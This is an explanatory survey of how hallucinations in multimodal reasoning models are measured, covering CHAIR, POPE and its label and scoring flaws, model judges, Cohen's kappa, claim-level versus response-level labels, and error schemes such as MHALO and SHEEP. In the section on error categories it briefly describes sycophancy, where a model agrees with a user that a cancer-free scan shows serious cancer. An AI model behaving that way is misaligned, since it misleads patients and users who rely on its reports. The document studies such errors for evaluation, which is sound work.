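# Automatic fine-grained evaluation of hallucinations in multimodal reasoning models

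## Multimodal hallucinations and the yes-or-no scores first used for them

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, video or audio as well as text. Its answers sometimes contain hallucinations, which are statements that the input or established knowledge contradicts or does not support. For example, a model may mention a bench that isn't in the photograph, or read a rising line on a chart as a falling one. In 2018 researchers introduced a count of invented objects in image captions, and the tests that followed mostly marked each answer right or wrong. Fine-grained evaluation also records which statement is false, what kind of error it is and how much it matters. Automatic evaluation uses software, often a second model, because checking long answers by hand is slow and expensive.

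### From an image and a question to text

*From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides a multimodal model into three parts: an encoder for each kind of input, a module that fuses the inputs, and a large language model. A typical image encoder cuts the picture into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers called a visual token (Vo, *From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). In text, a token is a word or part of a word. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that appears in several of the studies below, divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into squares of 14 by 14, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens.

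The fusion module converts the visual tokens into the language model's format. The language model then receives the image and the question as a single sequence and outputs only text. According to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), the model is not trained to predict the visual tokens. To write each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the text it has already written, then picks one. Nothing in this process compares the finished sentence with the image. Once the text mentions a kitchen, "sink" becomes a likely next object, even if the image doesn't show one.

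A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called the reasoning chain, before its final answer. Asked how many people at a table wear glasses, an ordinary model outputs "three". A reasoning model might first write that five people sit at the table, that the two on the left wear glasses and that the woman at the far end does too, before answering "three". In Zhu and colleagues' formal account, each step depends on the input and the previous step, and the answer depends on the last step. The chain makes it easier to follow how the model reached its answer, but it also contains many more statements that can be false, and a false one near the start can affect everything after it.

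### Unfaithful to the input, or false about the world

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by what they conflict with. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with the input, as when the image shows apples and the model describes peaches. A factuality hallucination conflicts with established knowledge, as when the model identifies a landmark as the Egyptian pyramids but the photograph shows the Louvre in Paris. The second example is borderline, because the model could just as easily have misread the building's shape as not known the building. Finer categories of error need rules for such cases.

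A statement can lack support without contradicting anything. For image captions, the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes objects that are definitely absent from the picture (intrinsic hallucinations) from objects whose presence it cannot confirm (extrinsic hallucinations), such as a phone inside a closed bag. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) includes the same kind of case for factual claims, where a statement sounds like a fact but no known evidence can verify it.

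Whether a statement is a hallucination can depend on the reference it is checked against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model asked where Holmes lives answers that he is fictional and has no real address, which is wrong according to the passage but right about the real world. Liu and colleagues therefore want every evaluation to state its reference and which source takes precedence when two disagree. They count an answer as hallucinated only if at least one of its claims is false by that reference, and they classify claims of unknown status separately. This definition is narrower than one that includes unsupported statements, and two evaluations that differ on this point will report different hallucination rates for the same answers.

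### CHAIR: counting invented objects in captions

The first of the two older scores is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) builds it on COCO, a Microsoft image collection with labelled outlines for 80 kinds of everyday object. A program splits each caption into words, makes them singular and maps synonyms onto the 80 names, so that "player" becomes "person". It handles two-word names separately, so that a hot dog does not count as a dog. It then looks up each object in a list of what the picture contains. The list combines the outlines with human-written captions because each source has gaps. COCO outlines dining tables but not coffee tables, and people seldom mention everything in a scene.

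There are two formulas, and lower is better for both:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

One photograph in the paper shows a woman on the phone and no bench. A captioning model produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The caption mentions three objects (person, cell phone, bench) and one is invented, so its CHAIRi is 1/3, or 0.33, and its CHAIRs is 1. A second model wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone. Its caption mentions two objects, neither of them invented, so both scores are zero. Over the two captions together, CHAIRi is 1/5 = 0.20 and CHAIRs is 1/2 = 0.50. The caption with the invented bench scored higher on CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption resembles human ones, with 0.87 against 0.54.

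Rohrbach and colleagues compared models on the usual COCO test images and found that between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained an invented object, depending on the model. Training a model directly for a higher CIDEr score often increased this share. For one model, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2 while the share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. The models that hallucinated most also tended to make the mistakes that a language model would make from the preceding words alone.

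CHAIR suited the short captions of 2018 better than the longer output of the chat-style models that followed. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the first LLaVA model for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images. LLaVA's CHAIRi score rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and its ranking relative to MultiModal-GPT reversed. A model has more chances to invent something in a longer caption. CHAIR also needs hand-written rules to match words to its 80 object names, and these rules can fail on free text.

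### POPE: asking about one object at a time

Li and colleagues proposed asking models directly about objects in an image instead of having them write a caption. Their test, Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation (POPE), asks "Is there a … in the image?" and accepts "yes" or "no". It has three versions, each with 3,000 questions. Each version uses 500 COCO images and asks six questions per image, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The versions differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version draws them by chance, the popular version takes the objects most common in the whole collection, and the adversarial version takes those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image. For instance, the adversarial version may ask whether there are skis in a snowboarding scene.

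The main POPE score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose a test has 20 questions, ten of them about objects that are in the picture. A model answers "yes" 12 times and is right nine times. Precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are right, 9/12 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the objects really present that it confirmed, 9/10 = 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 ÷ 1.65 = 0.82

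A model loses precision when it invents objects and recall when it overlooks real ones. The harmonic mean of the two stays close to the smaller value, so perfect recall cannot make up for very poor precision.

On POPE, a model that answers "yes" to every question has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. MultiModal-GPT did this on the popular and adversarial versions. An F1 in the high sixties is therefore almost uninformative, which is why Li and colleagues also report how often each model answers "yes". InstructBLIP, one of the better models, had nearly the same recall on the random and adversarial versions (93.9% and 93.3%), but its precision fell from 85.1% to 67.7%. The objects it wrongly reported were mostly ones that would have fitted the scene.

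Li and colleagues also argued that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. Across four wordings of the prompt, LLaVA's F1 on POPE had a standard deviation of 0.78 points, against 3.22 for CHAIRi. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the POPE questions under the standard wording. All four of its F1 scores lay between 66.67 and 68.65, at or just above the score of a model that always answers "yes", so they had little room to vary.

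POPE was still in use in late 2026, although several audits had by then found faults in it, some of them in the answer key. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 images. Of the questions marked "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer (a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, for example) and 13.8% were ambiguous; of those marked "no", 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. With corrected labels, the model that had ranked first of 17 by average F1 dropped to tenth. The effect grows as models improve, because more of their apparent errors are errors in the key. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single look at the image. Under POPE's original labels, 234 of those answers were wrong. Under the corrected ones, 137 of the 234 were right and 41 were removed as ambiguous, leaving 56 real mistakes.

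The scoring script can affect results as much as the answer key. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, scored one set of LLaVA-1.5 outputs on the adversarial version in two ways. The first method read the answer the model had written and gave an F1 of 82.2. The second compared the model's scores for two vocabulary entries, the lower-case "yes" and "no" without a leading space. The model never produced either entry in 9,000 questions, because it always wrote the capitalised forms with a leading space. The second method turned 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers into "yes", and F1 fell to 76.1. Five of the six hallucination-reduction papers in their survey had reported improvements on this version smaller than that 6.13-point gap. None of the six papers states how it read the answers, so a reader cannot tell whether the improvements are genuine.

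A third doubt is whether a model has to look at the object to answer "yes" correctly. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, deleted 75% of the visual tokens at random and found that accuracy on POPE fell by only about 3% for two of the models they tested. When they blacked out the object, the share of "yes" answers fell from 93–99% to 67–94%, depending on the model. Replacing the object with an unrelated one was a more telling test, because a black patch in the shape of a dog still suggests a dog. Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of these cases. With no image, accuracy dropped to roughly chance, so the models do use the picture, but often they need only the general scene to answer.

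### Judges, agreement and overlap

Two further benchmarks from 2023 tested for more kinds of errors. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) paired original images with edited ones, such as a map with two states swapped, so that a model answering from memory would fail on the edited version. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added questions about attributes and about contact between objects. It also scored how much of the picture a description covers, since a model can otherwise avoid hallucinations by writing very little.

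HallusionBench also used an early judge, a model that evaluates another model's output. GPT-4 received the question, the reference answer and the tested model's reply, without the image, and marked the reply correct, incorrect or unclear. Its verdicts varied from run to run, so Guan and colleagues averaged three runs. For the strongest model they tested, the judge put accuracy at 65.3% and human graders put it at 67.6%. Unlike CHAIR's word list, a judge can assess free text on any subject, but its verdicts have errors of their own, so someone has to check them against human judgments.

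Two totals can match while the individual verdicts differ, so the check has to compare verdicts one by one. Suppose a person and a judge each go through the same 20 statements. The person marks four as false. The judge also marks four as false, but only two of them are the same. They agree on 16 statements of 20, or 80%. A judge that never marked anything as false would also agree with this person on 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

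κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each of them uses each verdict. Both call 20% of the statements false and 80% true, so their chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. For the judge that calls every statement true, chance agreement is 0.80 and kappa is 0.

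Precision and recall can also be used to score judges, but the positive cases are now errors, unlike in POPE. In the example, the judge flagged four statements, of which two were false according to the person, so its precision was 0.5. It caught two of the four false statements, so its recall was also 0.5. AMBER had already taken a similar approach by computing both measures on the questions whose true answer is "no", so its F1 scores are not comparable with POPE's.

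A judge that has to locate an error may mark nearly the right words, so scoring its answer as either right or wrong is too coarse. Intersection over union measures how closely two marked spans match by dividing the length they share by the total length they cover. If a person marks words 5 to 10 of a sentence and the judge marks words 8 to 12, they share three words and cover eight, so the score is 3/8 = 0.375. The same calculation works for boxes on an image, using areas, and for stretches of video, using seconds.

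## What a single label misses when a model reasons at length

Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 42 in the north and 30 in the south, and someone asks a reasoning model how much higher the north is. The model writes that the north bar is at 47 and the south bar is at 35, then subtracts to get 12. The answer is correct because both readings are too high by 5. A check of the final answer passes this response, but the reasoning chain contains two perception errors, which are false statements about what the image shows. If the user then asks for total sales, the same readings give 82 instead of 72.

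A second model might read both bars correctly, make a mistake in the subtraction and answer 13. Its chain has one reasoning error, an inference that does not follow from the statements before it. If only the final answer is checked, this model fails and the first passes, even though the first misread both bars.

A response-level label, a single yes-or-no verdict on the whole response, doesn't solve the problem either, because it marks both chains as hallucinated. It also gives that mark to a chain that reads both bars correctly and answers 12 but mentions in passing that the green bars are blue.

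### How length changes the label

A claim is the smallest statement in a response that someone can check by itself. If every claim has the same probability p of being false, and errors occur independently, the chance that a response with n claims contains no error is

share of clean responses = (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that writes 10 claims per response and gets 2% of them wrong will produce error-free responses 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). A model that writes 100 claims per response and gets 1% wrong will do so 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The second model is half as likely to be wrong on any given claim, yet 63% of its responses would be labeled hallucinated, compared with 18% of the first model's. To reach 82%, it would need an error rate of about 0.2% per claim, a tenth of the first model's.

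The label carries some information here, since the second model's responses contain one false statement on average, against 0.2 for the first. But it combines how often a model is wrong with how much it writes, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

Response length also strongly predicts hallucination in real data. *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark for chest X-ray interpretation, measures this with AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response is longer than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 means length has no predictive value. Across all models the AUC was 0.782, and for three of them it was between 0.88 and 0.91. A statistical predictor that used only length reached 0.843, and adding three more features, including the model's confidence, raised it only to 0.858. Difficult images may explain part of the link between length and hallucination, since they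 could lead to both longer answers and more mistakes.

*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in commercial models. Google's Gemini models, which write at length, had a higher yes-or-no hallucination rate than OpenAI's GPT models (32.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 27.7% for GPT-5.2, for example). But rates computed over individual claims suggested that Gemini was not substantially more prone to hallucinate.

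The formula assumes independent errors, but real errors tend to cluster. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of hallucination detection in text models, describes a snowball effect in which a first error leads to others. Suppose the second model's 100 claims form 20 blocks of five, and each block has a 1% chance of being entirely false and is otherwise entirely true. Any given claim is still false 1% of the time, but the share of clean responses is now 0.99²⁰, or 82%, the same as the first model's. So the response-level label also depends on how errors are spread across responses.

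Length may not directly cause the errors. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) altered the image or text a model worked from, and hallucinations then appeared earlier in the response. The paper suggests that the model's reliance on context, especially on its own earlier text, contributes to the hallucinations.

In their 2025 survey, Chen and colleagues argue that as models reason more and produce more complex output, evaluation should automatically report the degree, type and impact of hallucinations. They want it to separate minor inconsistencies from critical errors and to identify sources, such as a misrecognised object or a violation of common sense. For the chart example, such a report would list two perception errors of five units each, with no effect on the answer. If the question had asked for the total, the type and degree would have been the same,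 but the answer would have been wrong by ten.

### Reasoning models compared with their base models

Developers usually make a reasoning model by training an ordinary model further to write out its steps. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing*, tested whether this training makes multimodal models hallucinate more. They compared eight reasoning models with their base models, which were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL with 3 or 7 billion parameters. On five benchmarks that mainly test perception, every reasoning model did worse than its base model. One, for example, counted three people in a picture of four.

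On four perception benchmarks, the base models scored highest. Models trained further with only reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good output, came second. Models that developers first trained to imitate written-out solutions and then trained with reinforcement learning came last.

Liu and colleagues examined attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it computes the next one, as a possible explanation. The reasoning models gave less weight to the visual tokens and more to the instruction than the base models did. The weight on the visual tokens fell further as the reasoning chain grew longer. This fits the idea that the models increasingly write what sounds likely instead of what the image shows, but attention weights alone do not prove it.

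To study length directly, the researchers made the same model write shorter or longer chains. They did so in three ways:

- They capped the number of tokens the model could spend on reasoning.
- They stopped the model partway and appended the word "Wait", which prompted it to continue.
- They changed the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. They averaged these over long chains and over short chains, took the difference, and added between −0.15 and 0.15 times that difference at every layer. Positive values lengthened the chain and negative values shortened it.

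As reasoning got longer, accuracy usually rose at first and then fell. Longer chains helped with mathematical questions, while short or moderate ones worked best for questions from a hallucination benchmark. Leaving the reasoning section empty lowered accuracy on both kinds of task, so some reasoning helped these models even with perception.

Liu and colleagues also built RH-Bench, a test of both abilities, from existing benchmarks. It has 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions, some multiple-choice and some open-ended. For open-ended perception questions, GPT-4o compares the response with the correct answer and scores it from 0 to 6. A score below 3 counts as a hallucination.

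Their summary score, RH-AUC, measures how perception holds up as reasoning improves. They run a model at several chain lengths and record its reasoning accuracy R and its perception accuracy H at each. They rescale both so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, put the pairs in order of R, and compute the area under the line that joins them:

RH-AUC = sum of (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) × (Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ) ÷ 2 over neighbouring pairs

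Here is an invented example with three lengths:

| Chain length | Reasoning accuracy | Perception accuracy | Rescaled R | Rescaled H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0.8 |
| Medium | 48% | 62% | 0.8 | 1 |
| Long | 50% | 52% | 1 | 0 |

The first pair of neighbours contributes 0.8 × 1.8 ÷ 2 = 0.72 and the second 0.2 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.10, so RH-AUC is 0.82. If the rescaling uses each model's own lowest and highest values, as here, the score reflects only the shape of the trade-off, so lowering all three perception accuracies by 20 points would still give 0.82.

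Of the nine reasoning models in the main comparison, Ocean-R1-7B had the highest RH-AUC, 0.63, and also produced the shortest reasoning chains. Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones. The amount of training data did not reliably predict the score. R1-OneVision-7B, with about 157,000 examples, scored 0.46, while MM-R1-7B, with 6,000, scored 0.57. RH-AUC can rank models differently from accuracy, so anyone choosing between models needs the perception and reasoning accuracies as well. ThinkLite-VL-7B was more accurate than OpenVLThinker-7B on both perception (63.3% against 59.2%) and reasoning (50.4% against 48.9%), but its RH-AUC was lower, at 0.52 against 0.54.

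Longer responses have more chances to contain an error, but that cannot explain why the reasoning models did worse on multiple-choice questions, where only the chosen option counts. However, all the models came from one family, and Liu and colleagues compared finished models without retraining any under controlled conditions, so they describe their conclusions about training data as observational.

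### From the chain to the answer

Accuracy on perception questions does not show whether the false statements in a chain reach the answer. Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, investigated this mainly with R1-Onevision-7B. They asked it for detailed descriptions of images, separated the thinking from the answer, and used CHAIR to measure the rate of invented objects in each part. The correlation between the two rates was above 0.96. While writing its answer, the model gave the image less than 4% of its attention and the chain nearly all the rest, leaving aside the system and instruction tokens.

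A description largely repeats what the chain already contains, so a high correlation is unsurprising. A difficult image could also cause errors in both. The result may not carry over to questions whose answer is a new quantity computed from the chain. In the chart example, the subtraction removes both errors.

Ma and colleagues then looked at where in the chain the errors occur. They divided chains into segments and labelled a segment "divergent" if the model was following associations more than describing the image, and normal otherwise. GPT-5 proposed the labels and three graduate-level annotators checked them. The hallucination rate was about five times as high in divergent segments as in normal ones. Part of this gap may come from the labelling, since an annotator who notices that a passage departs from the image has a reason to call it divergent.

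They also tried to prevent the errors. Their method computes a score called visual entropy, intended to measure how uncertain the model is about the image when it chooses a word. When the score passes a threshold, the method treats the step as divergent and makes words with high scores less likely. The following results are for PixelReasoner-7B, another reasoning model:

| Where the method intervenes | Descriptions with an invented object | Accuracy on MathVista (maths) |
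|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 22.0% | 62.6% |
| Normal steps only | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| All steps | 16.1% | 61.4% |
| Divergent steps only | 15.4% | 64.0% |

The effect is small in normal steps partly because those steps have low scores, so the method has little to change in them. The experiment is still better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the chain's wording and the errors decreased. It also suggests that false statements are concentrated in certain steps, which a label for the whole response cannot show.

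A model's confidence in its final answer cannot replace a check of its reasoning chain. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same data, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. The entropy of the answer (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers) predicted hallucinations with an AUC of 0.899 for the direct version, but only 0.492, about the level of chance, for the reasoning version. Entropy within the reasoning chain predicted them better, with an AUC of 0.786, as did the chain's length, with 0.776. Length is not always a dependable signal, though, since it is only weakly linked to error on MM-THEBench, a benchmark for reasoning chains.

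### Studies in which reasoning helped

Other studies found that reasoning reduces hallucination. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) gave models medical questions with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step." In the current version, which covers 11 models and seven tasks, step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to over 97%.

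These were text questions, so perception errors could not occur. Some required the model to notice that none of the options was right or that the question was nonsense, and others required it to recall the title of a medical paper from its identification number. Kim and colleagues describe scoring that gives one point for a right answer and subtracts a quarter of a point for a wrong one, so a false step that leaves the answer unchanged does not affect the score.

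There is some evidence that reasoning helps with images as well. Kim and colleagues cite a method that has a model write X-ray and CT reports in fixed steps: identify the anatomy, look for signs of disease, then draw a conclusion. It reduced the most serious hallucinations by 38% compared with ordinary report writing. On *VisRes Bench* (2025), a test of visual reasoning, thinking mode improved every model's accuracy at all three levels. Without it, the open-source models scored close to the 25% expected by chance. Both results fit the length experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which leaving the reasoning section empty lowered accuracy.

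The most direct comparison for multimodal hallucination comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B with thinking on and off. Because the model stays the same, differences in training cannot explain the result. They tested two versions of the model, one after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and one after reinforcement learning (RL). The table gives the percentage of responses marked as hallucinated, overall and for three groups of questions:

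| Version | Thinking | Overall | Objects | Instructions | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | Off | 37.5 | 32.0 | 48.8 | 36.0 |
| RL | On | 37.0 | 29.6 | 52.1 | 35.2 |
| SFT | Off | 39.6 | 33.5 | 50.4 | 39.7 |
| SFT | On | 36.2 | 29.4 | 50.9 | 33.5 |

The RL version's overall rate changed by only 0.46 points before rounding, or about ten responses on the benchmark's 2,170 questions. The overall rate does not show that errors about objects decreased while errors in following instructions increased. The instruction group includes questions that a model should decline, such as one asking for the last digit of pi. The RL version failed to decline 90.5% of these without thinking and 98.0% with it.

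Zhou and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning can make a model less factually accurate. They note, for example, that Qwen3-VL-8B reasons better than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B but hallucinates more (32.7% against 29.8%). Those two models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the MiMo-VL comparison is the better test, and it does not show a general increase in hallucination.

### Why the results differ

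The disagreement comes partly from the tasks. *HalluWorld* (2026) asks models about a context that it supplies. A model can answer the perceptual questions by reading the context carefully, but the causal questions require it to work out what would happen next. With extended thinking, the error rate of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 3.7% to 1.7% on perceptual questions and rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on causal ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. *HalluWorld* hypothesizes that thinking helps when the model can find the answer in what it is given, but that in open-ended prediction it may lead the model to invent more plausible intermediate states. This would also fit the medical results, since many of those questions have a definite answer that a model can check against the options.

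On this account, perception should improve with thinking, but Liu and colleagues found that it got worse. One possible reason is that a model can reread a text repeatedly, whereas a long chain of reasoning about a photograph may rest on one early, mistaken look. Another is that the models differ. Liu and colleagues tested small models adapted from one base model, often with mathematical training data, while MiMo-VL and the Claude models are later systems with a thinking mode that developers can switch on or off. No study here ran the same test on both groups, so it remains a plausible guess that model generation explains the difference. All of these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

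The studies also measure different things. *VisRes Bench* and Kim and colleagues score only answers, while Ma and colleagues count invented objects separately in the reasoning chain and in the answer. A model's answer score can improve while its chains contain more false statements, as the chart example shows on a small scale. To find out whether reasoning increases hallucination in a particular model, an evaluator would have to run it on the same questions with thinking on and off, and report errors by type, separately for the chain and the answer.

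### When one label is enough

A single yes-or-no label for a whole response requires fewer verdicts than labeling each claim, and it is easier to agree on. Evaluating 1,000 responses of 100 claims each takes 1,000 verdicts instead of 100,000. Two annotators only have to decide whether each response contains an error, whereas labeling claims also requires them to agree on where one claim ends and the next begins.

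A more detailed score can agree less with human judgment. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison with human annotations, the yes-or-no rate had a kappa of 0.48, while two claim-based rates had kappas of 0.34 and 0.29. Even 0.48 leaves considerable disagreement, and people who judge a response as a whole may agree more with a score that does the same. Still, splitting a response into claims can introduce new errors, and an evaluator has to show that the benefits outweigh them.

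Claim-level labels add little for short answers. If a user asks what value the north bar shows and the model replies "47", the response has one claim, so the response-level and claim-level labels are the same. Response length also no longer helps predict hallucination on the short, targeted questions in *HalluCXR*, where its AUC was only 0.449, slightly worse than chance. For long responses, a yes-or-no label can still help select which ones to examine claim by claim. That label has to cover the reasoning chain as well as the answer, or the response with the misread chart will pass the filter.

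## Deciding what counts as an error and which text to judge

Before marking anything, an evaluator has to choose the categories of error, set rules for doubtful statements and decide which text to examine.

### Five sets of categories

In their survey, Chen and colleagues sort errors about an image by level. Object-level errors concern what an object is, where it is or how many there are. Attribute-level errors concern details such as colour or posture, and scene-level errors concern events, the setting or relations between objects. Two further categories cover common knowledge and specialist knowledge.

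*MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao et al., 2026) uses categories designed for reasoning chains. It separates perception and reasoning errors from knowledge errors, in which a model misremembers or misapplies a fact it learned in training. *MHALO* (Cai, Gu et al., 2025) divides 12 error types between perception and reasoning. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang et al., 2026) adopts the same 12 types with more precise definitions.

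Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark, UniHall, around objects, instructions and knowledge. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) presents SHEEP, a dataset with the simplest scheme. Its five labels are "invention" for things that are not in the image, "mischaracterisation" for things that are there but wrongly described, and one each for misread text, wrong counts and anything else.

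In the table, OCR (optical character recognition) means reading text in an image, and grounding means linking a word to the right part of the image.

| Scheme | Main categories | Finer types | No separate category for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey by Chen and colleagues | Object, attribute, scene; common and specialist knowledge | Object type, number, location; colour, shape, posture; relations, events | Faulty inferences and calculations |
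| MM-THEBench | Knowledge, perception, reasoning | Knowledge: commonsense, world, domain. Perception: recognition, OCR, spatial, count, audio, grounding, temporal. Reasoning: deductive, inductive, spatial, arithmetic, causal, decision, instructional | Agreeing with a false premise |
| MHALO | Perception, reasoning | Perception: object, OCR, and numerical, colour, shape and spatial attributes. Reasoning: numerical and spatial relations, logic, calculation, knowledge, misunderstood question | Sound and events over time |
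| UniHall | Object, instruction, knowledge | Object: existence, attribute, relation. Instruction: context, failure to refuse, sycophancy. Knowledge: fact, reference, detail | Faulty inferences and calculations |
| SHEEP | Invention, mischaracterisation, OCR problem, miscounting, other | None | Faulty inferences, calculations and knowledge |

Different schemes can define perception and reasoning errors differently. In one of MHALO's examples, a model picks the wrong pillow when asked which of two is closer to the camera. Cai and colleagues call this a spatial relation error, which they count as a reasoning error. Huang and colleagues define spatial perception as reading positions and depth directly from the image, so the same mistake would be a perception error under their scheme. A model's share of perception errors could therefore differ between the two benchmarks even if its responses were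 the same.

Some statements, such as one that names a landmark, depend on both perception and knowledge, so Huang and colleagues allow one step to have several labels. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but when such a step is wrong, the labels do not show whether perception or knowledge failed.

UniHall has categories for model behavior that the others would record only indirectly. Suppose a scan shows no cancer, but a user asks whether the cancer in it is very serious and the model says yes. UniHall labels this sycophancy. SHEEP would label it an invention, which doesn't show that the user's question helped prompt the error.

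### The chart example under two schemes

In the earlier chart example, the north bar shows 42 and the south bar 30. One model read them as 47 and 35 and still got the right difference of 12. A second read both correctly but subtracted wrongly, and a third called the green bars blue. MHALO and SHEEP would classify these errors as follows:

| Statement | MHALO | SHEEP |
|---|---|---|
| The north bar is at 47 (misread against the axis) | Numerical attribute | Mischaracterisation |
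| The north bar is at 47 (misread from a number on the bar) | OCR | OCR problem |
| 42 − 30 = 13 | Calculation error | Mischaracterisation or other |
| The green bars are blue | Colour attribute | Mischaracterisation |

SHEEP's labels can mark 13 as wrong because the chart contradicts it, but they can't show that the mistake is in the subtraction. MHALO's labels can show this if the model writes out its steps. If the model writes only that the north is 13 higher, nobody can tell whether it misread a bar or subtracted incorrectly. Jin and colleagues found that their reviewers sometimes disagreed over these two types of error, which they call numerical attribute and calculation errors.

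The first model's readings also give a total of 82 instead of 72. The addition is correct, so 82 is not a reasoning error. But it contradicts the chart, so it is an error under SHEEP's definition. The chain contains two or three errors, depending on whether the total is counted as one.

### Rules for doubtful statements

Mickus and colleagues published the full instructions they gave their annotators. For hedged statements, annotators ignore the hedge and check the underlying claim, so "it looks like a bus" is an error if the vehicle is a van. But elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe expressions of uncertainty as desirable behaviour that annotators should not mark, so a reader who saw only that passage might not mark the bus statement as an error.

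SHEEP generally counts a factual statement as a hallucination if the image cannot confirm it, even if the statement is true. The instructions give the example of a model that places a generic tropical beach in Thailand. SHEEP accepts plausible inferences from visible evidence, such as placing a street in Paris when the Eiffel Tower is in the background.

This rule works for descriptions but is too strict for reasoning chains. To solve a geometry problem, a model may need to state that an angle at the edge of a circle is half the corresponding angle at the centre. The statement is true, but the diagram does not confirm it. Under MM-THEBench, it would count as a correct knowledge step. Even on SHEEP, annotators were inconsistent in marking general knowledge that was correct but hard to verify, according to *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), which describes a detection system built for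 a competition on the dataset.

Another option is a separate class for subjective content or content that is not about the image. The survey *Fake Artificial Intelligence Generated Contents (FAIGC)* (2024) describes a detection method that labels such text "analysis" and sorts the rest into accurate and inaccurate. For reasoning chains, it makes sense to check general facts against outside knowledge and keep a separate class for those that cannot be checked.

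SHEEP does not count omissions, because its annotators judge whether a response is true, not whether it is complete. Huang and colleagues count omissions that matter for the question. Their definition of a perception error includes ignoring available visual evidence, and they list the steps each question requires, so a missing step lowers a model's score. A model asked to compare north and south, for example, does not have to mention the bar for the east.

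SHEEP's instructions are for finished answers, so they do not cover mistakes that a model corrects later in its reasoning. Suppose a model writes that the north bar in a chart is at 47 and then, "Wait, it is 42." Counting the first reading shows how often the model misreads charts, while ignoring it shows which errors remain at the end. An evaluator can track both by marking the error and recording that the model corrected it.

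This works only if the judge is given the correction. When a chain is too long for their judge model, Huang and colleagues first split it at cues such as the word "Wait" and later compare its steps with the reference in groups. If a misreading falls in one group and its correction in the next, the judge is not given both together during that comparison.

A hypothesis that the model tries and drops should not count as an error, because the model never asserted it. A model might write, "If each gridline is worth 10, the north bar is at 84, which is more than the axis shows, so each must be worth 5." The model derives the value of 84 from a supposition and uses it to reject that supposition. The value should count as an error only if the model later relies on it as a fact.

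The last rule concerns how much text to mark. SHEEP's annotators mark the fewest characters that need changing or deleting to make the answer correct, and MHALO follows a similar rule. This sometimes allows more than one choice. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a picture shows a black shirt and white pants, but a model writes "black pants". Changing "black" to "white" or "pants" to "shirt" would fix the error, so annotators could mark either word.

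### How far people agree

SHEEP also shows how consistently people can apply such rules. It contains 20,000 responses, 5,000 each in Chinese, English, French and Italian, and at least three people annotated each response. Many of the images and questions are meant to provoke errors, for example by showing a three-legged cat or asking about something that is not in the image.

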